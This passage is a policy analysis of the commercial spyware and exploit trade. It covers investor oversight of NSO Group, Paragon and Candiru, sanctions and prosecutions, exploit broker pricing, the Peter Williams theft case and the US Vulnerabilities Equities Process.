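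Greece has therefore convicted the sellers and cleared the officials who might have used the product, while Poland has charged people over the use of NSO's spyware but nobody at NSO. Dilian objects to the Greek outcome. He says that Intellexa sold only to governments, that they were responsible for how they used the product, and that he will not be a scapegoat. In July 2026 Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026) reported that he had said in a court document that he lawfully sold Predator to the Greek authorities. Two opposition parties asked prosecutors to act on the statement. Dilian has an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but if he is right, a government that bought the spyware has gone unpunished while its supplier faces prison.

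Prosecutors have not pursued that possibility. In November 2026 the Supreme Court's prosecutor, Evangelos Bakelas, shelved the wider case again after a serving intelligence officer filed a complaint (Μουστάκα, *Στο αρχείο και πάλι η υπόθεση των υποκλοπών*, 2026).

### The four-part test

None of the measures clearly passes all four parts of the test described earlier.

| Measure | Cut money or customers? | Changed conduct? | Reduced abuse? | Stopped the trade moving? |
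|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List, on NSO | Probably, through lenders and partners | No good evidence | No good evidence | Unclear |
| WhatsApp's lawsuit | Slightly, after the cut in damages | Disputed | Unknown | No, it protects one app |
| Treasury sanctions, on Intellexa | Perhaps, by 2025 | No, sales went on | Perhaps, by 2025 | No |
| Greek convictions | Too early | Too early | Too early | Too early |

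NSO would dispute the table's second column. It says it has built a strong human rights and compliance programme, and in its latest transparency report it mentions its part in the Pall Mall Process, a British and French effort to agree on responsible use of such tools. British and French officials replied that they had never invited NSO and that anyone could answer the public consultation. The Serbian infections are stronger evidence than either statement because they came after NSO had announced a new chairman and a new phase of accountability. Those changes had not prevented the kind of abuse that led to its blacklisting.

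It is hard to tell whether abuse has fallen, because Apple's warnings and better forensic tools may turn up more cases even if it has. Two confirmed Pegasus infections in Serbia in one year could reflect a customer that uses the spyware heavily, or a local organisation that is unusually good at checking phones. But they rule out the strongest claim for blacklisting NSO, that it would make Pegasus too weak or too risky for governments to use on their critics.

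The court order covering WhatsApp leaves NSO free to reach the same users' phones through another app or the phone's own software. Sanctions on Intellexa extend automatically to companies that the listed parties own at least half of, but not to a new company in somebody else's name. An American official described the group in 2024 as an "opaque web of corporate entities" built to avoid accountability. ICIJ found that several executives linked to Intellexa had set up businesses in Portugal. One of these is a skincare company that Hamou founded, so an executive's move does not always mean that the spyware trade has moved too.

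Neither American measure gave a firm willing to reform a clear way to get the restrictions lifted, either. The Commerce Department does not seem to have published what NSO would have to do to leave the Entity List, so NSO spent its money on lobbyists and looked for well-connected owners. Publishing conditions might have used the pressure better. The department could have required an independent audit of customers, proof that NSO had ended contracts after abuse, and cooperation with researchers who find infections. NSO might have refused, since an honest audit could have driven away some of its remaining customers, but the department would then at least have had a clear answer to the lobbyists.

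The Greek convictions could matter more than the sanctions if they survive the appeal, because an executive can't escape a prison sentence by abandoning a company. But such convictions are possible only in countries where executives have worked and prosecutors are willing to act. Victims are also bringing civil claims. In July 2026 eight people whose phones had carried Predator sued Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1m each, and their lawyer promised more suits (The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026)). Unlike the WhatsApp award, these claims are for harm to the people under surveillance. If all 87 known targets won the same sum, the total would be €87m, probably more than the American investors agreed to pay for NSO. Intellexa is a sanctioned group of shell companies and may have little money left to collect, so the 13 individuals are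 the more important defendants. The court is due to hear the first claims in April 2027.

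## How investors oversaw NSO Group, Paragon and Candiru

Novalpina Capital, a London private equity firm, controlled NSO's board from early 2019 until mid-2021. It had far more power than a venture investor with a single board seat, so if any investor could restrain a seller of intrusion tools, Novalpina should have been able to. American firms have since bought two of NSO's Israeli rivals, Paragon and Candiru.

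### Counting the investors

The Atlantic Council keeps the main public dataset on the spyware trade. In September 2025 Roberts and colleagues extended it to 561 entities in 46 countries, covering 1992 to 2024. They found 34 new investors, 20 of them American, which raised the number of American investors from 11 in the previous edition to 31.

An "entity" can be a vendor, supplier, holding company, reseller, investor or individual. Of the 130 entries the researchers added, 55 were individuals and four were vendors. Each entry needs a public record, such as a company registration, and public evidence linking it to spyware, which may come from journalists, court papers or leaks. The researchers counted an older entity as active in 2024 if they found no sign that it had closed. The eleven American investors from the first edition may therefore not have invested new money that year, although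 Roberts and colleagues write that all 31 American investors reportedly did.

The dataset counts each investor once, whether it buys a whole vendor for $900m or holds 1% of one. The count also doesn't show who sits on a vendor's board or can dismiss its chief executive. It therefore can't show whether American money in the trade has tripled, or whether Americans control more of it.

Roberts and colleagues also write that the United States has three times as many investors as the next three countries, which does not fit the rest of the data. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* lists 31 investors in the United States, 26 in Israel and 12 in Italy. The United States therefore has about 1.2 times as many as Israel and 2.6 times as many as Italy. The threefold figure probably comes from the growth in American investors from 11 to 31, a factor of 2.8. The claim might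 also be true of new investors alone, because all the other countries together had only 14 of those.

The US lead over Israel in number of investors is uncertain, because six overlooked Israeli investors would be enough to put Israel back in first place. Company registries in Israel, India, the United Arab Emirates and the British Virgin Islands publish little, while those in Britain and Czechia show a company's full history. *The US is now the largest investor in commercial spyware*, an article in WIRED, gives 31 investors for the EU single market plus Switzerland, out of 128 worldwide, which is as many as the US has. The increase in American investors is much better established than their lead.

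### Novalpina and its promises

Stephen Peel and Stefan Kowski, both formerly of the private equity firm TPG, founded Novalpina with Bastian Lueken in 2017. NSO was one of the investments of its €1bn first fund. NSO had revenue of $250m in 2018 and was reportedly worth $1bn, according to CyberScoop's *Rights groups probe investments in NSO Group’s private equity firm*.

Peel led the deal and answered the critics himself. In *Novalpina Capital's reply to NGO coalition letter*, Peel (2019) promised "a new benchmark for transparency and respect for human rights" and full compliance with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should find out what harm their business does, prevent it and help put it right. In September 2019 NSO adopted a human rights policy based on those principles.

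The promise of transparency was already in doubt by then. In March, Peel had told rights groups that Novalpina had looked into the reported abuses of Pegasus and found nothing to substantiate them. Citizen Lab had by that time identified 25 people in Mexico, including at least one child, who had been wrongly targeted with Pegasus. The groups asked for his evidence, and Peel replied in May that Israeli law prevented him from disclosing some of the information they wanted.

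Control of the board allowed Novalpina to question NSO's managers about abuse, but secrecy prevented it from proving to outsiders that it had done so properly. Citizen Lab's *Letter to South Yorkshire Pensions Authority on Novalpina Capital Investment Fund* (2019) argued that this secrecy ruled out effective oversight altogether. That may go too far, since an owner can drop a bad customer without telling the public. But outsiders could not tell whether an owner had investigated carefully or just accepted the managers' word.

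### What the pension funds asked

Novalpina got part of its money from public pension funds. Citizen Lab wrote to one of them, in South Yorkshire, England, whose investment policy listed human rights as a consideration. Citizen Lab asked how the investment in NSO fitted that policy and what the fund had told its members.

The fund's director, George Graham, told CyberScoop that his staff had questioned Novalpina at a routine meeting and arranged a call with Peel. He was "content with the approach being taken by the manager" but wanted more detail on practical steps. He said the authority published its holdings every quarter but could hardly inform some 160,000 contributors and pensioners about each investment. Oregon's public pension fund said it did not comment on companies held by private equity funds in which it was a limited partner. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which manages the state's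 oil wealth, did not reply.

These answers reflect how such funds work. Limited partners commit money before they know which companies the manager will buy, and usually have no vote on individual purchases. News of an abuse had to pass from NSO's customer to NSO's staff, then to its managers, to Novalpina, to the pension funds and to the pensioners. People at each step had a reason to pass on less than they knew. South Yorkshire at least asked, but it had to rely on the account of the firm it was questioning.

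### How the fund broke up

Novalpina lost control of NSO because its founders fell out. Matthews (2021), in *Novalpina to lose control of EUR 1bn debut fund*, traced the dispute to disagreement over how to invest the remaining money. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Financiers behind NSO Group in struggle for control of private equity firm* cites a Guardian report that Peel's voting rights were suspended as a result of the conflict.

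In July 2021 the limited partners voted to remove Novalpina as the fund's manager. The law firm CMS Holborn Asia's *Removing a fund's manager* put the vote at 99.6% and called such removals extremely rare. A statement from the fund's side on Business Wire attributed the vote to the founders' rift and the decision to buy NSO. In its own statement (PR Newswire, 2022), Novalpina stressed that the investors had removed it "without cause", a contractual term meaning that they did not have to show misconduct. It said that in return they owed it the value of its stake and its share of the profits. Novalpina and its affiliates had committed close to €80m, about 8% of the fund.

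The vote is therefore poor evidence that pension funds punished Novalpina over spyware. If Novalpina had owned only harmless companies, they might well have kept it despite the quarrelling, or they might have removed it anyway. The vote does show that limited partners can act almost unanimously when their own money is in danger, and that doing so can be expensive and slow. Novalpina and the fund were still in court more than a year later.

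The new manager, the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, learned less than Novalpina had. In a May 2022 letter, it told members of the European Parliament that NSO's managers had "ignored and/or frustrated" its questions about whether the company was operating lawfully. Slashdot's *NSO Group Keeping Owners 'in the Dark', Manager Says*, which quotes the Financial Times, also reports that the fund owned 70% of NSO. A 70% owner can normally replace directors who refuse to answer, but Berkeley had taken over an indebted, blacklisted business and may have feared that replacing them would destroy its remaining value. Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch member leading the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, said the letter raised concerns at the core of the problem, according to Techzine's *‘NSO Group is keeping its owners in the dark’*.

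### Paragon, the responsible vendor

Paragon's founders, who include the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and veterans of Israeli military intelligence, started work on a phone spyware called Graphite in 2019. To avoid NSO's fate, they sought advice in the United States and raised money from American venture capital groups before approaching any customers, according to a Financial Times article reproduced in Packet Storm's *Cyberweapon manufacturers plot to stay on the right side of US*. The advisers included WestExec, a consultancy that Antony Blinken co-founded before he became secretary of state. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) adds that WestExec helped write Paragon's ethical commitments, and that Paragon spent at least $380,000 on lobbying in Washington from 2023 to 2025.

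Paragon also asked for a list of countries it could sell to without American objection. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the list had 35 countries, most of them in the EU. The list restricted Paragon's sales, and venture funding did not prevent that. Paragon's American investors probably favoured the restriction, since the company's value depended on staying off the blacklist that had ruined NSO. In 2022, the New York Times reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration used Paragon's Graphite.

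The strategy was profitable. In late 2024 AE Industrial Partners, a Florida private equity firm, bought Paragon for $900m, a price reported in Globes' *Cyberattack co Paragon agrees SPAC merger at $1.25b valuation* (2026). It then merged Paragon with REDLattice, an American company that sells hacking tools and services to defence and intelligence agencies. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) found that Andrew Boyd, a former senior CIA executive, and James McConville, a former US Army chief of staff, were on the board of a company linked to REDLattice. Boyd is now REDLattice's chief executive.

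### The Italian cases

In January 2025, weeks after the purchase, WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users in more than two dozen countries. Citizen Lab later confirmed infections or attempts against two journalists and two activists in the Italian cases. Several targets had criticised Giorgia Meloni's government or helped migrants at sea. Paragon cancelled its contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services, reportedly because Italy had broken a term that forbade targeting journalists or civil society.

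Uren (2025), in *Good News*, a newsletter published by Lawfare, sees the cancelled contracts as Paragon's attempt to limit abuse, since the company had vetted its customers and acted when misuse was found. Few vendors have publicly dropped a Western European government. But WhatsApp found the misuse, not Paragon or its new owner, and there is reason to doubt that either could have. Sandvik (2026), in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, relays a WIRED report that Paragon has no technical means of detecting misuse by its customers or cutting off those responsible. Sandvik, a security researcher who works with journalists, also faults the company for cancelling the contracts instead of investigating.

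Paragon says its system stops working about 12 hours after it stops receiving updates, which would let the company cut off a customer. This helps only if the company knows when to do it. As a warning, Sandvik cites Citizen Lab's finding that Russia used tools from Cellebrite, a phone-forensics company, to get into an activist's phone after Cellebrite had cancelled the contract.

Government customers probably prefer a vendor that cannot see their targets, because those targets are secret. But this also hides most of what an investor's due diligence could otherwise discover. AE Industrial could read Paragon's contracts and its list of approved countries before buying, but Paragon could not have produced a monthly report on whom its customers were targeting. Limiting sales to 35 friendly countries is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if Italy, a founding member of the EU, was one of them.

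### Executive Order 14093 and the immigration contract

In late 2024 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a one-year, $2m contract with Paragon. The government soon suspended the contract to check whether it complied with Executive Order 14093, which restricts federal use of commercial spyware.

The order bars federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government, such as spying on journalists, activists or political opponents to suppress dissent. Agencies must also consider how the vendor responded, for example whether it cancelled the contracts that created the risk. They may still buy spyware for testing, and an agency head can waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

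These terms gave Paragon a strong commercial reason to drop Italy. While ICE's contract was on hold, evidence emerged that somebody had used Graphite against Italian journalists and activists. Such evidence can disqualify a product, and Paragon could respond to it by ending its Italian contracts. The Trump administration lifted the suspension in 2025, and Panagiotopoulos reports that it did so for drug trafficking cases. The order probably influenced Paragon's conduct, although it did not block the sale in the end.

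The weakness of the order lies in what it leaves out. It is mostly about misuse abroad, so an agency can satisfy it while giving little account of its own plans for the tool. Members of Congress have been trying to fill the gap:

- In July 2026 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, demanded that ICE explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.
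- In August Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the government's use of spyware and other hacking tools. Starks (2026), in *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*, reported the request.

In October 2025 a human rights group invited AE Industrial, Paragon's owner, to respond to lawmakers' claim that ICE's use of Graphite spyware threatened Americans' freedom of movement and speech. The firm did not reply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AE Industrial Partners did not respond to regarding Graphite spyware use*.

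### Paragon's exit

On 28 September 2026 REDLattice announced that it would go public by merging with Bold Eagle, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which is a listed shell that raises money to merge with a private business. Smalley (2026) reports in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* that the group's revenue was $267m for the year to June, up 29%. Paragon supplies 85% of that, or about $227m, according to גלעד (2026) in *חברת הסייבר ההתקפי שהקימו אהוד ברק ובכירי 8200 יוצאת לוול סטריט*, published in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Paragon's revenue is therefore almost as large as NSO's was in 2018, though that does not prove that NSO's former customers moved to Paragon.

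The merger values the whole group at $1.25bn. If Paragon accounts for 85% of the value as well, its share is about $1.06bn:

$1.06bn ÷ $0.9bn = 1.18

A gain of 18% in just under two years is roughly 9% or 10% a year, less than half of what private equity firms usually seek. AE Industrial may do better if it borrowed part of the price or paid some of it later. On these figures, though, it has good reason to want faster growth before it sells its remaining shares, and the obvious way to get that is to add customers. No public information shows which countries the 29% increase came from, so outsiders can't tell whether Paragon has kept to its list.

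A listing should make that easier to check. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that public companies have to disclose more and that shareholders can vote on their conduct or sell their shares. She also saw the listing as a bad sign for policymakers trying to limit the spread of spyware. The group's filings will probably describe its legal risks and its dependence on large customers. Government secrecy may still keep the customers' names out of the filings, and shareholders who bought a fast-growing defence stock may not ask who the customers are.

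Campaigners have again turned to pension funds. On the day of the announcement, the digital rights group Access Now wrote to four of them about their investments in AE Industrial Partners (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026, *Beware of spyware*). AE Industrial raised $1.28bn for the fund that holds REDLattice, and its investors and others had the chance to put nearly $870m more directly into that fund's companies. The pension funds cannot take back money they have already committed, but they will have more influence when AE Industrial asks them to invest in its next fund. A large pension fund could then make a promise about spyware a condition of investing. South Yorkshire, by contrast, asked its questions after Novalpina had bought NSO.

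### Candiru, bought while blacklisted

Candiru, which now calls itself Saito Tech, went on the Entity List with NSO in November 2021. It hired the law firm Arent Fox that year to get it removed, and a second firm also lobbied for its removal during part of 2022, but neither succeeded. In April 2025 an American firm, Integrity Partners, bought Candiru for $30m. Panagiotopoulos quotes the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist describing the purchase as a way to "bypass US sanctions". Candiru was still on the list a year later.

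The purchase of Candiru, like the later purchase of NSO, appears to have been legal, because the Entity List does not cover investment. But both new owners need a licence to send American servers or software to the companies' engineers, unless those engineers move to an unlisted company.

Prices give some idea of what a listing costs a vendor's owners:

| Vendor and buyer | Year | Reported value or price | On the Entity List? |
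|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, Novalpina and founders | 2019 | $1bn | No |
| Paragon, AE Industrial | 2024 | $900m | No |
| Candiru, Integrity Partners | 2025 | $30m | Yes |
| NSO, American investors | 2025 | Several tens of millions | Yes |

Vendors that were not on the US Entity List sold for many times more than those that were. Listing does not explain the whole gap, since Candiru was probably much smaller than the other two and NSO had heavy debts and a lawsuit to settle. Still, investors in an unlisted vendor can see that they could lose most of their money if it is listed. The low prices also create an opportunity for buyers who expect to get a vendor off the list and profit from its removal. Such buyers have more to gain from good connections in Washington than from better customer checks, unless the government makes those checks a condition of removal.

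### The Pall Mall Process and investors' promises

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. The United States, Italy and Greece joined the opening declaration, along with technology companies and civil society groups. Israel, where NSO, Paragon and Candiru have their engineers, did not join. In April 2025 the process produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments supported. The code asks states to regulate the trade and to use such tools under the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency.

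The code is voluntary and carries no penalty. A government that breaks it risks embarrassment, which governments in Greece and Italy have survived. The code is more likely to be useful through national laws and purchasing rules. If 20 governments refused to buy from vendors that failed a minimum standard, a firm like Paragon would lose many of the customers it most wants.

Setting a standard for vendors is harder than setting one for states. The organisers turned to it after the code for states and held a public consultation, and NSO has advertised its participation. The work was still under way in 2026. Paragon's case suggests that an industry code should require a record of targets that an independent inspector can read and a way to cut off a customer at once. Vendors will probably resist both requirements, because each would make their products less attractive to secretive agencies. Without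 them, a code would mostly repeat what Paragon and NSO already promise.

In 2024 a group of investors led by Paladin Capital Group, an American firm that invests in cybersecurity, also announced voluntary principles for investing in such technology. These principles share the weakness of the code for states. They are also unlikely to change who invests, because an investor who never meant to buy a spyware vendor can sign without changing its plans, and one who does can decline to sign. Campaigners have instead tried to help investors who already hold shares in surveillance companies, and Access Now has published a due diligence guide for them.

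### Does American money weaken American policy?

Roberts and colleagues point out that the United States has blacklisted spyware vendors, sanctioned their executives and restricted its own purchases, while American investors have financed companies that sell to abusive governments. They call the purchase of Candiru a "critical enforcement gap". They propose modest remedies. They want the government to find out how much American money goes into spyware abroad, require investors to disclose these investments, and help them with due diligence.

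Uren draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. He argues that American investors want US government contracts and fear US sanctions, so Washington can influence a vendor they own far more easily than one owned elsewhere. He writes that an investor who lets a spyware company behave recklessly "may as well just light their cash on fire". He wants the government to tell investors in advance what counts as reckless, instead of punishing vendors afterwards.

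Most of Uren's evidence comes from Paragon, which sold only to countries Washington approved of and dropped a customer that embarrassed it. American government contracts can't have mattered much to Paragon, as the $2m from ICE is less than 1% of its annual revenue, unless it has much larger American sales that are not public. Fear of being put on the US Entity List must have mattered more. But that fear influenced Paragon long before an American firm owned it, so it is not clear that American ownership added anything.

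American ownership also gives vendors more influence over Washington. AE Industrial spent $1.1m on lobbying in 2025, though it owns many other companies with business before the government. A company run by former CIA and Army leaders, and soon to be owned by American shareholders, would be much harder to blacklist than a foreign one, and the Entity List is meant for foreign parties. Uren called the Trump administration's attitude to abusive spyware the "wild card" and had seen no convincing evidence that it cared enough to make the issue a priority.

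Each reading could be right about a different vendor. Washington has leverage over Paragon because its owners still have a good reputation and a high valuation to lose. It has much less over Candiru, whose buyer paid a price that already reflected the blacklisting. The obvious reform is to require a licence to buy shares in a blacklisted company, as the US government already does for selling it a server. That would have let officials block the Candiru deal or attach conditions to it, such as an independent audit of customers. The risk is that a blacklisted vendor would sell itself to an owner in a country whose government does not care whom the vendor supplies. But the United States could still impose Treasury sanctions on such a vendor, and a low sale price would give its founders less reason to build another one.

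## Exploit brokers and the market for unpatched flaws

Spyware vendors such as Paragon and NSO need a steady supply of exploits because Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws the spyware depends on. The vendors find some flaws themselves and buy others, often through exploit brokers. These brokers pay researchers more than a software maker would, on condition that the maker never hears about the flaw.

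### How a sale works

A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone's messaging app will usually write a working exploit before looking for a buyer. Selling directly to a government takes contacts that few researchers have, so most need a broker. That broker may sell to another one, and the researcher may never learn who uses the exploit, according to a Lawfare podcast. The broker tests the code, agrees a price and normally bars the seller from offering the exploit to anyone else. The final buyer is either a government agency or a spyware vendor that needs another exploit to combine with those it already has.

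Exploit brokers' contracts rarely become public. The best examples come from the prosecution of Peter Williams, an executive who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes their terms. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell one tool for $500,000, with $300,000 due first and then two payments of $100,000. Under its contracts, the broker owed the first payment once it had confirmed that the code worked, and the later ones only if the code kept working. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support on one tool for $10,000 a month. Sellers offer support because a software update can break an exploit even when the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw.

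Under the June contract, 40% of the price depended on the flaw staying unrepaired, so a seller who reported it to the software's maker would have lost $200,000. The broker would have angered its customer, which would have lost its access. Everyone who signs such a contract therefore wants the flaw to stay unrepaired, and the software's users have no part in the deal.

Buyers cannot easily check whether an exploit has been sold only to them. Industry experts told Roberts and colleagues that some brokers and resellers sell the same exploit to several vendors. If one vendor's customer uses it carelessly and the product's maker patches the flaw, all the vendors lose the exploit.

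### What brokers pay for secrecy

Crowdfense, an exploit broker based in the United Arab Emirates, publishes a price list. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares it with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by TrendAI's own bug-buying programme. The contest's organisers report every flaw to the software's maker. The table adds the rewards that Apple (2025) announced for flaws in its own products.

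| Target | Crowdfense's offer, early 2026 | Reward if the maker learns of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, without any action by its user | $5m–$7m | $2m from Apple since November 2025, over $5m with bonuses |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, complete chain | $1.5m | $85,000–$200,000 (Pwn2Own, 2024) |
| VMware ESXi, breaking out of a virtual machine | $500,000 | $150,000–$250,000 (Pwn2Own, 2024) |
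| Windows, turning limited access into full control | $100,000 | $30,000–$90,000 (Pwn2Own, 2024) |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000–$25,000 (Pwn2Own, 2024) |

The premium brokers pay for secrecy varies a lot. For the Windows flaw, the best prize is only $10,000 below the broker's price, while for Chrome, Crowdfense pays at least seven times the top prize. Apple narrowed the gap for iPhones when it doubled its main award from $1m to $2m, although its bonuses apply only to harder cases, such as bypassing the phone's Lockdown Mode or finding a flaw in a test version of the software.

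The gap is also smaller than the list prices suggest, because the seller carries some of the risk that the flaw will be fixed. If a broker pays half of a $5m price in instalments, and there is an even chance that the flaw is fixed before any of them fall due, the seller can expect $3.75m. A researcher who goes to Apple also gains public credit and can work openly afterwards.

Software makers spend little on bug bounties in total. Apple has paid just over $35m to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each. Google paid about $17m in bounties in 2025, according to ForkLog. By comparison, the exploit broker Crowdfense set aside $30m for a single buying programme in 2024, with payouts of up to $9m, according to SecurityWeek.

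Brokers advertise prices to attract sellers. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20m for a complete iPhone or Android chain, when its rivals Zerodium and Crowdfense listed no more than $2.5m and $3m respectively. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said the rivals had not updated their lists and were probably paying more. Listed prices can still reflect real deals. Prosecutors found that a $2m contract Williams signed that December was consistent with Operation Zero's public offer.

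Zerodium, which the founders of the French exploit seller Vupen started in 2015, was the first broker to publish a full price chart. PrivacyTools' *Zerodium* lists it as defunct since 2025, though Roberts and colleagues still treat it as an active marketplace.

### Intermediaries and their hidden customers

Roberts and colleagues held two round tables in November and December 2025 with people from offensive hacking companies, security researchers and some intermediaries, and interviewed others individually. They distinguish brokers from resellers, which matters for regulation because a broker may be one person with a list of contacts, while a reseller normally has a company, staff and contracts that an official could inspect.

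Participants said that each broker in a chain adds 10% to 15% to the price, so a $1m exploit that passes through three brokers would cost the final buyer between $1.33m and $1.52m. These figures are anecdotal, but one documented sale also included a large markup. The reseller MATIC added nearly $1.5m when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau.

Higher prices keep some smaller states out of the market. Intermediaries also let in buyers whom the law would otherwise exclude, which seems more important. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, yet in 2018 it bought Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought an Intellexa product through Toru Group, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands, which had bought it from Intellexa's reseller, Passitora. In Mexico, resellers of Pegasus wrote contracts so vague that they concealed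 both the product and its maker.

These chains make customer vetting nearly useless. A researcher can check the broker, and the broker can check the next broker, but nobody near the start can vouch for the government at the end. The round-table participants added that buyers concentrate on a few targets, chiefly iPhones and Android phones, so brokers have little reason to stock anything else.

The study recommends making brokers and resellers disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies when they bid for government cyber contracts. It also proposes a voluntary certificate that would bring faster export licences for low-risk sales. Disclosure is the stronger measure because an agency can refuse to buy from a bidder who won't name its suppliers, whereas brokers who sell to abusive governments would not apply for the certificate.

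### Brokers' money and national supply

A broker needs cash to buy exploits and earns a margin on each sale. A broker with $1m that spends it all on one exploit at a time, adds 15% to the price of each and sells six a year earns $900,000 a year before costs, without growing. It does not need a stock-market listing, and revealing its sales to outside investors could frighten off its customers. None of the three brokers above appears to have raised venture capital.

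Brokers are therefore mostly free of the pressures that venture funding puts on XBOW or Twenty. A broker has no reason to publish flaws before a funding round or to add customers before an exit. It also has no outside director or pension fund that campaigners could write to, so investor diligence can't be used to influence it. It needs secrecy because of what it sells, whoever finances the business. Outside capital may matter more to the people who supply brokers. One participant in the round tables said researchers and intermediaries in Israel could get investment to prove that exploits for less obvious targets would sell.

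American suppliers have a harder time, according to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an earlier Atlantic Council report that draws on interviews with researchers, officials and executives of offensive companies. Contracts come irregularly, so a small firm may have plenty of work one year and none the next. American agencies also prefer to buy through large contractors and insist on very reliable, stealthy exploits, which cost more. Middlemen with government connections push prices up further.

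China has built a cheaper system. Since 2021 its rules have required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, so officials can learn of a flaw before most users have a fix. According to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, these rules, together with state-backed hacking contests and private contractors, probably sustain one of the world's largest reserves of usable flaws. DeSombre Bernsen also writes that Chinese agencies buy in a more decentralised way and keep using exploits after a fix exists, against targets that have not installed it.

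*Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) concludes from her report that the United States must strengthen its supply of exploits to stay competitive. That may be right for its intelligence agencies, but every extra flaw they buy and keep secret also stays unpatched in Americans' phones and computers. More spending would also give contractors more exploits, which their staff can steal.

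### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris, makes exploits for the United States and its close allies. L3Harris created it from two firms it bought in 2018, Azimuth and Linchpin Labs. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to general manager of Trenchant.

In April 2022 he opened an email account as "John Taylor" and offered a stolen exploit to Operation Zero, which agreed to pay about $240,000. Over the next three years he sold it eight exploit components. The contracts totalled more than $4m, of which he received at least $1.3m in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors say he also earned over $2.25m from Trenchant in the same period.

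Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which protects against outside hackers, but Williams had legitimate access. He copied the files to a portable drive in the company's Washington and Sydney offices, then removed anything that identified him or his employer. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker, and the company began an investigation, which Williams oversaw. The investigation found no breach of the network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an offline device to the internet. Trenchant dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, and prosecutors say that Williams stood by while the man took the blame (Zero Day (2026)).

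The export rules and Trenchant's policy of selling only to allies did not stop him either, because both work only if the person in charge obeys them. The thefts came to light when a component turned up for sale, two and a half years after the first deal. The FBI ran its own inquiry alongside the company's, and the company gave it its findings in November 2024. Williams signed the $500,000 contract the following June, while the FBI was still investigating. Agents interviewed him in July 2025 and confronted him later that summer, when he confessed. Court documents don't show how they connected him to the sales. An investigator who did not report to Williams might have found him sooner.

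Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, that Williams had chosen the ones least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors could not prove he knew they would go to the Russian state. That defence is weak because Operation Zero had publicly said that its buyer was a non-NATO country, and Williams sold at least one more tool after recognising that a South Korean broker had his code.

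On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3m, a house and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). The court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10m, though prosecutors had wanted $35m. Williams had estimated that two of the tools alone had cost Trenchant about $35m.

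The United States sanctioned Operation Zero on the day of the sentencing. The Treasury froze any American assets of Zelenyuk, his company and several associates, as it had done with Intellexa. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department used a law against the theft of trade secrets for the first time. The sanctions probably do little direct harm to a Russian broker that sells to Russian agencies. They matter more to its suppliers, because an American who sells it an exploit now breaks the law even if the exploit is the seller's own work. No published data show whether Operation Zero has bought fewer exploits since.

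A stolen exploit can also spread widely. In 2025 Google found Coruna, an iPhone-hacking toolkit with 23 components. A surveillance vendor's government customer used it first, then Russian spies used it against Ukrainians, and finally Chinese criminals used it widely to steal cryptocurrency. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*. Nobody has publicly proved that the toolkit leaked through Williams.

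### How governments decide what to keep

When an American agency learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known, it is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the secretariat, which tells the other agencies about the flaw. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If they disagree about what to do, a board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Its members come from intelligence, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury.

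The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying or police work. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven working days. Each year the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret. Britain published a similar process in 2018.

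The US government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to a headline in Zero Day about the first public report on the process. The government did not say how many it kept, so outsiders can't work out what share it discloses.

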